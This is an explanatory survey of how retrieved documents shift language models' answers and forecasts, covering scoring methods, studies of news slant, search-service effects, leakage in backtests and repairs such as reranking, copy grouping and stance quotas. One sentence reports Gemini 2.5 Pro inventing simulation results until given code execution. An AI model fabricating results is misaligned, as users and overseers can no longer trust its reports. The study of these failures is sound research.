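Retrieval can also reduce a bias that a model learned in training. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, measured stereotypes about groups such as nationalities, religions and professions in Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. They then added five retrieved passages to each prompt. Bias scores fell for nine of the ten types of stereotype, all except socioeconomic status, and the overall score fell from 2.72 to about 2.3. Several earlier studies had found that retrieval made social bias worse.

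Parihar and Cheng suggest that varied outside text counteracts stereotyped predictions. But they didn't test unrelated passages, so any added text might have had the same effect. Their results fit that possibility, since passages from Wikipedia and from a general web crawl lowered the score almost equally.

The benefit disappeared when the model reasoned step by step. The overall score was then 2.77 without retrieval and about 3.5 with retrieval. Builders who rely on retrieval to reduce stereotypes should therefore test the system with reasoning on, if that is how it will run.

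### When a changed answer is an error

A system retrieves documents so that its answers can change, and Zheng and colleagues therefore warn that a changed answer is not necessarily an error. A change is a sign of distortion only if the documents were unrepresentative or the model changed its answer more than they justified.

Errors are clearest when the reading gives a model no reason to change its answer. In another of Zheng and colleagues' tests, five open models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as packaging, more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Praise for the wrong product raised its chances of being picked by 19 points, and criticism raised them by 17. Drawing attention to a product mattered far more than whether the review praised or criticized it, so the effect resembles agenda-setting more than persuasion.

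When the reading does justify some change, the auditor can calculate how strong the model took the evidence to be. If its probability goes from p₀ to p₁, then by Bayes' rule it has acted as if the likelihood ratio were

[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

Suppose a model gives a minister a 20% chance of resigning, then reads a news report and raises its estimate to 69%. The odds of resignation have risen by a factor of about 9. If past cases show that such reports are three times as likely before a resignation as otherwise, the odds should only have tripled, which would put the estimate at 43%. The model moved as far as two independent reports of this kind would have justified, since 3 × 3 = 9.

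Filbry and colleagues made this comparison in an invented world of proteins and gave the models every probability they needed. Without reasoning, the models updated badly. Newer ones often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, the models came close to the exact answer in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code. It then did about as well as the ideal calculation. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models can overreact in a coin-tossing task, giving extreme predictions when the evidence supports moderate ones.

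News articles don't come with likelihood ratios, so a model that can do the arithmetic may still misjudge how strong the evidence is. Better reasoning also can't make up for articles that an earlier step dropped.

Questions of value, such as whether to keep the death penalty, have no correct probability to compare a model's answer with, and a model that changes its answer after reading a good argument has not made an error. The problem is that two users could ask the same question and get opposite answers because the retriever happened to return different books. An auditor can measure this by running the question with each book alone, then with both books in each order. The difference between the single-book answers shows how much the answer depends on the selection, and the runs with both books show whether the order matters.

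## Scoring retrieval-based forecasts against outcomes

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, unlike answers to questions of value. An auditor can run a forecasting system with and without retrieved articles, wait for the events, and see which version was more accurate. In one large test, small models forecast worse after reading real news. Newer models usually forecast better with search results, although their scores still depend partly on which search service supplies the pages.

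### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability p and the outcome y, averaged over N questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% on every question scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

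This is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by exaggerating or by retreating towards 50%.

Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose 3 of 20 bills become law. Forecaster A gives every bill a 15% chance. Forecaster B gives 60% to each of the 3 that pass and 40% to each of the 17 that fail.

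| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 15% | 43% |
| Calibration | Perfect | Poor |
| Ability to rank the bills | None | Perfect |
| Brier score | 0.1275 | 0.16 |

A lobbyist would learn much more from B, but A has the better Brier score because B's forecasts for the failed bills are far too high. Researchers often measure ranking with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. Retrieval can improve AUC and worsen the Brier score at the same time, so an auditor should report both.

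### The 2024 pipeline

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Lu and Zhang later used as a template. In this system, a language model writes search queries from both the question itself and sub-questions. For an election, the question alone mostly leads to searches for polls, while sub-questions also lead to searches about campaign finance and the economy.

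GPT-3.5-Turbo then rates the relevance of each article and discards the low scorers. To save money, it receives only the title and the first 250 words, so evidence near the end of an article can't affect the rating. The same model summarizes the remaining articles, using up to eight bullet points in Lu and Zhang's version. Other models work from the top summaries, write out their reasoning and give several forecasts. The system combines these with a trimmed mean, an average that limits the influence of extreme values.

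On 914 questions, the system scored 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on forecasting websites. Averaging the system's forecast with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than either. GPT-4 without any articles scored 0.208, but the improvement can't be attributed entirely to retrieval, because the full system also used extra training and several forecasts per question.

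### Small models that did worse with genuine news

Lu and Zhang tested this kind of pipeline on 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Their collection held 17.4 million news articles, and their forecasters ran on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To keep later information out, they used only articles that a web crawler had saved during the 60 days before the forecast date.

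Only 15% of the events happened. The average forecast was 20% when the model received no documents and 46% when it received three to five. But those averages come from different questions, and more likely events may attract more coverage. The ablation avoids this problem.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average forecast | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no articles | 0.159 | 33% | 0.707 |
| Qwen, with articles | 0.250 | 49% | 0.722 |
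| Qwen, with articles, base-rate prompt and stricter filter | 0.184 | 39% | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no articles | 0.192 | 42% | 0.719 |
| Hermes, with articles | 0.226 | 48% | 0.750 |
| A forecast of 15% on every question | 0.127 | 15% | 0.5 |

Articles made both models slightly better at ranking events but clearly worse on the Brier score. None of the versions beat the constant forecast of 15%. Market prices at the time of the forecasts scored 0.074.

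Almost all of the damage came from forecasts that were too high across the board. The Brier score splits into the squared error of the average forecast and the variance of the individual errors:

Brier = (p̄ − ȳ)² + Var(p − y)

For Qwen with articles, the first part is (0.49 − 0.15)², or about 0.116, and the remainder is 0.134. Without articles, the first part is about 0.032 and the remainder is 0.127. The upward shift therefore accounts for about 0.083 of the 0.091 increase. For Hermes, the remainder is 0.119 without articles and 0.117 with them. A builder with a record of past forecasts could remove much of this error by lowering all the probabilities.

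Lu and Zhang suggest that the models treat any article on the topic as strong evidence. When they added five invented articles that gave equal weight to both outcomes, the average forecast still rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. A lack of coverage of uneventful cases may add to the problem, as it did in the airline example.

Other small models have benefited from retrieval. *Hindcast* (2026) replayed prediction-market questions with and without access to an archive, and retrieval improved the Brier score of eight of its nine models, including Qwen3-32B, which went from 0.234 to 0.179. The two results don't contradict each other, because *Hindcast* used different questions and an archive of Reddit posts instead of news, but Lu and Zhang's result can't be treated as a general rule about retrieval.

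### What reduced the error

For the improved version of Qwen, Lu and Zhang told the model in its prompt that most questions of this kind resolve "no", that coverage of a possibility isn't evidence that it will happen, and that only concrete, confirmed developments justify a forecast far from the base rate. They also made the relevance filter stricter and halved the maximum number of articles to five. They made these changes together, so the results don't show which one helped.

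Lu and Zhang say the new prompt halved the upward bias. That is fair relative to the model without articles, since the average forecast was 16 points above that level before the changes and 6 points above it afterwards. Compared with actual outcomes, the average forecast went only from 34 points too high to 24. The prompt also gave the model the useful fact that most of the test's answers were "no". On questions where half the events happen, the same sentence could push forecasts too low. Lu and Zhang didn't test the new prompt without articles, so it might have done even better on its own.

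Lu and Zhang's instructions to the models help explain why publisher labels made no difference to the forecasts. The researchers asked the summarizer for specific details, data and analysis, and the forecaster for reasons on each side. Neither set of instructions mentions the publisher, and the researchers report that the forecaster's reasoning never took it into account. For an outlet's record to affect the forecast, a builder has to keep the outlet's name in the summary and tell the model how to use it.

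In a different change, the system made a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and took the median. This improved Qwen's original score from 0.250 to 0.222. Suppose the forecast is 20% with no article, 30% with any one of five articles, and 60% with all five together. The median of the six separate forecasts is 30%, so the number of articles no longer raises the forecast.

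Taking the median helps most when the articles repeat each other. If they are independent, their evidence should add up, and the median ignores that combined weight. It can also discard the one article that matters. If one of the five articles says the event has been officially confirmed and leads to a forecast of 95%, the median is still 30%. The method therefore suits a model that overreacts to a lot of similar coverage, but it might make a better forecaster less accurate.

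Planted articles moved the forecasts of all three systems substantially, and moved the version with the stricter filter the most.

Some of the movement in individual forecasts was noise. When Lu and Zhang ran the original Qwen system twice on the same questions, its forecasts differed by an average of 6 percentage points, and 12% of them crossed 50%.

### English-language news and the war in Ukraine

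Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, looked for a slant in one body of news. They used 111 markets about Ukraine on Polymarket, a website where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is roughly the event's probability. Sixty-five of the markets were about whether one side would control a certain place by a certain date, and 46 were about diplomacy.

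The researchers collected about 93,000 predictions from four models. Each model predicted the market price at intervals from six hours to seven days ahead, using different sets of information. The smallest set contained an overview of the market and its price data. Others added English-language news alone or all the English sources together (news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments). The largest set added Ukrainian military-analytical sources, including official casualty reports, a defense news site and 16 Telegram channels.

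When the English sources raised a model's estimate of the chance that Russia would capture a place, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. The rate was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it was the one model of the four whose training data extended past the outcomes. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the text, not from the models' ignorance.

The table shows each model's average error in forecasting the territorial markets seven days ahead, relative to predicting that the price won't change. A negative number means the model did better than that prediction.

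| Model | Price data only | With English news | With all English sources | With Ukrainian sources too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3% | −1.6% | +1.0% | −1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.5% | +5.9% | +15.5% | +12.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | +12.9% | +16.9% | +19.4% | +15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (knew outcomes) | −10.4% | −9.6% | −9.4% | not tested |

The three models that didn't know the outcomes made the largest errors with all the English sources, and the Ukrainian sources reversed part of the increase. These differences in error were not significant after correction for multiple tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, news alone accounts for only a small part of the increase, so the war map, the comments or the amount of material may have mattered more.

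#### Does the bias come from the text?

The matching error rates are weaker evidence than they look. Khandoga and colleagues compared them with 50%, which assumes that an upward change is as likely to be right as wrong. But only 3 of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes", and the price of an unlikely event tends to fall slightly in most weeks and occasionally jump. If prices fell in 70% of the weeks, a model that raised its forecasts at random would be wrong about 70% of the time, regardless of what it had read.

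The researchers also found that trusting only the models' downward predictions beat the no-change prediction. They think this suggests that upward predictions reflect the slant of the news. One would also expect this result if most prices were falling. Comparing the error rate with the share of weeks in which the price fell would help separate the two explanations.

The average shift in the forecasts is better evidence, because it compares the same model on the same questions. Adding the English sources raised the forecasts of Russian capture by 2.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4 for GPT-5-mini. Both increases were statistically significant, but the 0.5-point shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not. The researchers also reversed the questions, asking whether Russia would fail to capture a place, and report that the wording didn't explain the bias.

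The English sources probably shifted forecasts towards Russian success. The effect was about five times as large on Pro as on Flash, although Khandoga and colleagues say the two models share training data. Forecasts from Flash and GPT-5-mini already favoured Russian capture by 1.8 and 3.2 points before the models received any articles, which is more than the articles added. A control using neutral text would show how much of the shift came from what the articles reported.

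The Ukrainian sources lowered the forecasts by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the improvement wasn't significant across markets. They also made two of the three models worse on diplomatic questions. The 16 Telegram channels may have supplied missing facts, but they all had a Ukrainian perspective, so they may instead have offset some of the existing slant with their own. The result supports testing local sources on local questions, but not adding them to every question about the country.

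The study also counted which sources the models cited in their reasoning. Forecasts that cited the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, got the direction of the price right 51% of the time, compared with 62% for the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have cited it more often for places where the fighting was hard to predict. Citations are also a poor guide to what moved a forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed one article at a time from 354 questions and found a correlation of only about 0.2 between the change in the forecast and the change in the written reasoning.

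#### Are market prices a fair reference?

Khandoga and colleagues scored the models mostly against later market prices because few of the territorial events happened. They found that the market overestimated Russian captures by an average of 3.5 points. Their significance test treats 382 price readings from the same markets as independent, which makes this figure look more certain than it is. If about two more of the 65 markets had resolved "yes", the overestimate would have nearly disappeared.

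Market prices could also be too high for reasons unrelated to war coverage. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political markets are often too close to 50%. An event priced at 10% would then happen less than 10% of the time, and most of the territorial markets concerned events that didn't happen.

English sources brought the models' forecasts to 3.4 points above the market's, which were themselves 3.5 points above the outcomes, so the models were nearly 7 points too high. The researchers write that the models' 3.4-point bias nearly matches the market's 3.5, but the two figures have different baselines.

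Predicting a price is also a different task from predicting an event. If traders have already read the news, the price already reflects it, and a model that reacts to it again will do worse than one that repeats the current price, even if the news is accurate. Market prices are a reasonable check on whether a model knows more than traders do. Outcomes are the better reference for deciding whether coverage misleads a model about the world, though collecting enough of them takes much longer.

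### Rumors, recent headlines and mistaken names

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, looked at how individual forecasts went wrong after a model received news. They asked four models 150 questions, 25 in each of six categories, with and without up to ten news snippets. Their examples illustrate three kinds of error:

- **Rumor anchoring.** A model correctly doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After headlines said such a rise was likely, it switched to "yes", although the question required the tariffs to be in force.
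- **Recency bias.** A model gave the S&P 500 stock index a 34% chance of closing above 6,050 on a certain day. After articles about record highs, it raised this to 54%, and the index fell short.
- **Definition drift.** A question asked whether MATS applications would open in March. The model correctly took MATS for an academic program until the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

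The trucking show is clearly a retrieval error, and a filter that checks names against the question's background could catch it. The stock index is a less convincing example, since an event with a 54% chance fails to happen nearly half the time. Karkar and Chopra identified these patterns by reading the models' reasoning, which may not show what influenced the forecasts. They also don't report how common each pattern was.

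Averaging their results over the four models gives the following shares of correct answers.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| All six | 64% | 62% |

News changed which questions the models got right much more than it changed how many they got right. GPT-5, the newest of the four models, improved in four categories and got worse in none. Each category had 25 questions, so some of these category-level changes could easily be due to chance.

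Their Brier scores are less reliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40, which is impossible if its probabilities matched its answers. The score would be highest if all 22 correct answers were barely on the right side of 50% and the three wrong ones were given with complete confidence, and even then it would be only (22 × 0.25 + 3)/25 = 0.34. The scoring probably sometimes treated high confidence in "no" as a high probability of "yes". An auditor can avoid this by asking only for the probability of the event.

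### More news without better updating

A system that follows a question for weeks has to decide how much old news to keep. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) built 1,613 pairs, each with a question from the forecasting website Metaculus and a news item. It checked whether models moved their forecasts in the same direction as the website's users did.

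Given only the latest item, a 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the direction of the users' forecasts 35% of the time, compared with 32% when given every item since the question opened. An 8-billion-parameter model fell from 34% to 30%, and a smaller model stayed at 25%. These rates are close to what guessing would produce, since a forecast could go up, go down or stay the same.

Part of the problem was that the models gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, while any change in the users' forecast counted as a movement. Steps that coarse can't reproduce a two-point change in the forecast. But when Yuan and colleagues asked only for the direction of the change, the 8-billion-parameter model still did worse with all the news (44%) than with the latest item (49%).

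The users' forecasts are also an imperfect guide, because the researchers chose each news item by its similarity to a user's comment, and that item may not be what changed people's minds. The experiment is good evidence that adding more articles didn't help these small models, but weaker evidence about how a good forecaster should have updated.

### How current systems compare with professionals

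AI systems in late 2026 can still forecast well despite these failures. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

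Other evidence supports this. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the source of Lu and Zhang's questions. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the claim comes from the institute. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that specialized systems usually get the best results and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

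A contest scores a whole system, including its searches, its model and the way it combines forecasts, so a high score doesn't show that the choice of sources no longer matters.

### Changing the search results for newer models

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested how sources affect models released in mid-2026. They chose 150 questions that were open on September 14, and every two days they saved what four commercial search services returned. After the events, they gave the saved results to each model in order, so every model received the same evidence, none of it from after the forecast date. The table shows scores for the 144 questions that had resolved, based on search results from the service Tavily.

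| Forecaster | No search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| Market prices | not applicable | 0.176 |

Without search results, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Every model did better with them, but the improvement was statistically significant only for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini. Claude was badly overconfident when it gave low probabilities. Events it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time.

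Switching the search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst models. Most of that range comes from Serper, which scored worst at 0.255. The other three services were within 0.006 of each other, even though any two services returned mostly different pages. Serper supplies Google's ranked results, while Tavily and one other service supply page content or excerpts chosen for the query. The models didn't open the pages, so Serper may have scored worse partly because of the text it supplied, not only because of the pages it found.

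#### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Tao and colleagues also gave Gemini the outcomes and had it label whether each set of search results had pointed towards the right answer. The models forecast about as well as the market when the results pointed the right way, but when they pointed the wrong way, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.387 and the market scored 0.313. Because Gemini had the outcomes, it may have counted hints that nobody could have recognized in advance, so the exact split between the two groups of search results is uncertain.

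For the forecasts furthest behind the market, the same labeler attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. In one case, every service returned projections of at most 46,000 first-week sales for an album. The market gave sales above 50,000 a probability close to 100%, and actual sales were 61,000. Models also misread information. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three models gave this a probability between 43% and 60%, while the market gave it 6%.

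The newer models also have a different weakness from Lu and Zhang's. The four models' average forecast was as well calibrated as the market, but only about half as good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Finding the missing evidence might improve that separation, whereas lowering every probability wouldn't. Often, another search service had already returned that evidence.

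Rereading old evidence made little difference to the scores. Over the life of each question, Gemini's score averaged 0.232 when it reread everything collected so far and 0.228 when it kept short notes. The notes used half as much input and made the forecasts steadier, but they could also preserve a mistake. Before a Norwegian interest rate decision, softer inflation remained prominent in all four models' notes and their forecast probability of a rise gradually fell, but the central bank raised rates.

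These results cover one two-week batch of questions, nearly three-quarters of them about sports or culture. The researchers also fixed the search plan in advance, whereas a contest bot can keep searching until it finds what it needs.

#### Testing on past events

Builders often test a forecaster on events that have already happened and use a date filter to hide later articles. Tao and colleagues tried this on 60 of their questions and found that the filters failed to hide later information. Results from the search service Exa practically stated the outcome for 92% of the questions, mainly because its filter allowed undated pages. Gemini scored 0.080 using those results, far better than any model or the market did on evidence collected before the events.

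Karkar and Chopra also used Exa with a date limit. They removed the late articles they noticed, but undated pages may have remained and made news look more helpful than it was. Lu and Zhang's crawl dates are safer, because a crawler can't save a page before its text exists. A builder who can't get such an archive should save search results while the questions are still open, as Tao and colleagues did.

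## Choosing repairs and testing what they cost

A builder can change the search queries, the ranking, the set of documents, the way the model reaches a judgment, or what the reader sees. Changing the search can bring in documents that were missed, while later in the process the builder can only choose among the documents already found or weigh them differently. Any repair can reduce slant by making answers less complete or less accurate, so a builder has to measure slant, completeness, and accuracy.

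### Searching for what is missing

One way to widen a search is to start from possible answers. The system in *DIVERGE* (2026) gives a model an answer written from one viewpoint, has it write a question that the answer would fit, and searches with that question. In the dockworkers example, the answer "most talks like these end in a settlement" could lead to the query "How often do port contract talks end without a strike?" That query would match the table of past talks much better than the original query did.

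Each extra query adds a search and more documents to filter. The model can only search for views it identifies, and where the evidence strongly favors one side, extra queries may bring in weak pages supporting the other.

Adding a fixed set of sources is a cruder repair. The Ukrainian sources that Khandoga and colleagues added were deliberately one-sided and improved the results only slightly.

### Adjusting the ranking

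An embedder is a small model that turns text into embeddings. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tested whether retraining the embedder could offset the bias of a much larger language model. In their political test, a language model received the top-ranked document and chose between a liberal and a conservative answer, both defensible. They scored the choices and the retrieved documents from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative).

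They made 120 retrained embedders, half for politics and half for a similar test about men and women, and connected 40 of them to six models. The slant of the answers rose in a roughly straight line with the slant of the documents:

R = sE + c

R is the score of the answers, E is the score of the documents, s is how strongly the model follows them, and c is the lean that remains when the documents are balanced.

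Llama 3.1 8B's answers scored −0.50 with the original embedder, which scored −0.43, and zero with an embedder that scored 0.40. Linear interpolation between these points suggests that the answers would still score about −0.24 with a neutral embedder. The embedder therefore has to lean right to offset the model's own left lean.

This reduced retrieval quality somewhat. The embedder that suited Llama 8B scored 0.481 on a standard retrieval test, compared with 0.526 for the original, although the losses were smaller for the other models. Each correction also suits only one model, which is a bigger drawback. Llama 405B needed an embedder at 0.04 and Mistral 7B needed one at 0.53, so a builder who changes the language model has to redo the work. Some models follow the documents too weakly for any embedder to correct them.

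Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the idea to contexts of two, three or five documents, without retraining the embedder. For each rank, they set the probability that the document would come from the conservative collection and not the liberal one. They ran many combinations through four small open models and fitted a formula with a separate weight for each rank:

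R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + c

The formula explained 90% to 99% of the variation in political slant on combinations that weren't used to fit it. It did worse on some questions about men and women, explaining only 40% of the variation for Gemma 2 with five documents. On political questions, Llama and Gemma depended most on the early documents, while Qwen weighted the ranks more equally.

Suppose a model gives the first document a weight of 0.4 and the second a weight of 0.2, and its own lean, c, is −0.1. With balanced documents, its answers would stay at −0.1. Putting a conservative document first for 62.5% of the questions, while keeping the second position balanced, raises E₁ to 0.25. This adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which cancels the lean.

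The tuned reranker looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted slant within 0.1 of zero. The table shows some of the political results. Relevance is 1 if the system used the most relevant of the twenty candidate documents and 0 if it used the least relevant.

| Model | Documents | Slant before | Slant after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | −0.25 | +0.04 | 0.999 |
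| Mistral 7B | 5 | −0.365 | +0.08 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.877 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | −0.38 | +0.14 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | −0.145 | −0.155 | 1.000 |

Qwen overshot with two documents, and Gemma didn't improve. The repair lowers relevance more when the pool is lopsided. With two documents, Llama kept a relevance of 0.984 on the political questions but 0.885 on the questions about men and women, where about three-quarters of the biographies described men.

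The score can also be misleading. Gemma refused a third of the political questions when given five documents, and each refusal counts as zero, so a system that refused everything would look perfectly balanced. Because the score is an average, it would also be zero if half the users got a liberal answer and half got a conservative one, even though nobody had seen both sides.

### Grouping copies by origin

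A pipeline should identify which documents share an origin before choosing among them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found near-copies from other outlets for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out many matching articles.

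Their text detector compares the overlapping five-word runs in two articles and links the articles if the runs have a Jaccard index of at least 0.6. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of 600 rewrites by three language models.

To catch rewrites, the researchers compared the names, dates, numbers and quotations in the articles. If E(o) is the set of these items in the earlier article and E(r) is the set in the later one, the novelty of the later article is

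N = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|,

the share of its items that are new. An article with ten items, three of them new, has a novelty of 0.3. The test treats anything below 0.4 as a copy.

This caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. Agency credits, shared ownership and publication times could reveal some of the pairs it missed.

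Metales and colleagues then inserted true and false claims into real articles and had two small models decide which claims to accept. When the copies were rewrites, showing the model phi4 one report per group instead of every report cut the share of false claims it accepted from 67% to 14%. When the rewrites also contained invented details, the share fell only to 34%. Grouping had almost no effect when two outlets made the same false claim without copying each other.

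Phi4's acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's fell from 34% to 24%, because repetition had also increased its acceptance of true claims.

Grouping can also go too far. Suppose one agency sends three reporters to interview different people. Each report is right 65% of the time, the errors are independent, and all three reports agree. Starting from even odds, the correct estimate is

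0.65³ / (0.65³ + 0.35³) ≈ 86%.

Counting the agency once gives only 65%. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on similar problems with two sources and told them to count each source once. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the rule almost exactly, and the mean squared distance between their answers and the correct probability rose by 0.044. When reports from the same source always agreed, the same instruction reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030. A pipeline should therefore group documents that repeat the same evidence, not everything from one publisher.

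A language model could help with the grouping, but the builder should test it first. In *LaunderBench* (2026), some models identified relayed reports perfectly, while others treated them as first-hand testimony. The pipeline should also record how many outlets ran each story, since that number matters for questions about public opinion.

### Diversity reranking and stance quotas

Diversity reranking avoids filling the context with similar text. The usual method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), adds one document at a time. If q is the query, R is the set of candidates and S is the set already chosen, the next document is

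d* = arg max_{d ∈ R \ S} [λ Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) max_{dⱼ ∈ S} Sim(d, dⱼ)].

Sim is a similarity score, usually the cosine, and λ sets the weight given to relevance. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the context already contains one article. A near-copy with a relevance of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.95 to that article scores 0.45 − 0.475 = −0.025. A different article with a relevance of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, so it is added to the context instead.

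MMR is cheap because the embeddings already exist, and *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a system in which diversity reranking made answers more accurate. But articles with different content can all support the same conclusion. Here are five invented articles about whether a city should ban cars from its center:

- Florists explain that their vans can't reach customers.
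- A disability group describes how its members depend on parking.
- Engineers count more traffic on the surrounding streets.
- The enforcement cameras go over budget.
- A poll finds that most commuters oppose the ban.

These articles have little wording in common, so MMR could select all five, yet every one counts against the ban.

Duan, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* that similar wording can also express different views, so MMR may reject an opposing article as redundant. On a survey question about corruption, MMR covered three of the four views and missed the respondents who saw no corruption. Duan and colleagues trained a ranker to predict which document would add a missing view, and it covered all four within the same space limit. Training the ranker requires documents with labeled views. The gains were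 modest, and across four benchmarks the ranker covered at most 4.7 percentage points more of the views than the best alternative.

#### Two for, two against and one neutral

A stance quota directly controls how much of the retrieved material comes from each side. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, tested one on 210 controversial questions, five on each of 42 topics. They made the document pools lopsided by adding accurate documents that all took the same side. These made up an average of 6.4% to 18.9% of the debate documents on a topic. People checked 252 of the 588 added documents and found that the sources supported every claim in them.

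A model then answered each question from the five top-ranked documents. A second model labeled each answer as for (1), against (−1) or neutral (0), and the stance score was the average of these labels. The larger the one-sided share, the further Claude Opus 4.8's answers moved towards that side. At the highest share, the researchers also tested models from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, and the answers from all four moved the same way.

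The repair uses a small local model to label the top twenty documents by stance. It then selects the two highest-ranked documents in favor, the two highest-ranked against, and one neutral document. If the top twenty don't include enough documents of a given stance, it searches down to rank 50, and if that fails, it takes the next document by rank. The full version also includes a prompt telling the model that the documents may be unbalanced and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

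| Share and side of the added documents | No repair | Prompt only | Quota only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4%, for | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| 18.9%, for | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| 14.4%, against | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| 18.9%, against | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

The quota accounted for most of the improvement. The quota and prompt together brought the score 0.106 to 0.350 closer to zero across all four shares and both directions, although the two improvements at the lowest share could be due to chance. For the other four models, the repaired scores were between −0.034 and +0.063.

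MMR did worse than the quota in the pool where added documents opposing the proposal made up 18.9% of the total, with a score of −0.148. It selected slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did, so their number alone can't explain the slant. In the pool with documents added in favor, MMR's score of +0.197 was not significantly different from the quota's. The comparison slightly favors the quota, which could search down to rank 50 while MMR used only the top 20.

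The repair took little time to run. Labeling twenty documents on a graphics processor took about 1.5% as long as writing the answer, and on an ordinary processor it took 16% as long. Without adding documents to the pool, the repair raised a model judge's rating for coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 and hardly changed the rating for accuracy.

Yang and colleagues describe two ways the quota can fail. In 10 of 420 combinations of question and pool, the search found no neutral document, so an extra document for or against took its place. On whether to sell birth control over the counter, for example, the model received three documents in favor and two against.

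Wrong labels are a more common problem. At least one of the five selected documents was mislabeled for 30.5% of questions when the documents added to the pool were in favor, and for 23.3% when they were against. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents defended the machines by attacking online voting, and the classifier labeled both as against the machines because of these attacks. The context appeared to meet the quota, but it contained four documents in favor, one neutral and none against.

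A quota also risks false balance on questions of fact.

### Separate judgments and the median

Another repair has the model judge each document separately and then combines the results. Suppose five documents lead to forecasts of 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.70. The mean is 0.33 and the median is 0.25. If the highest forecast were 0.99, the mean would rise to 0.39 and the median would stay the same.

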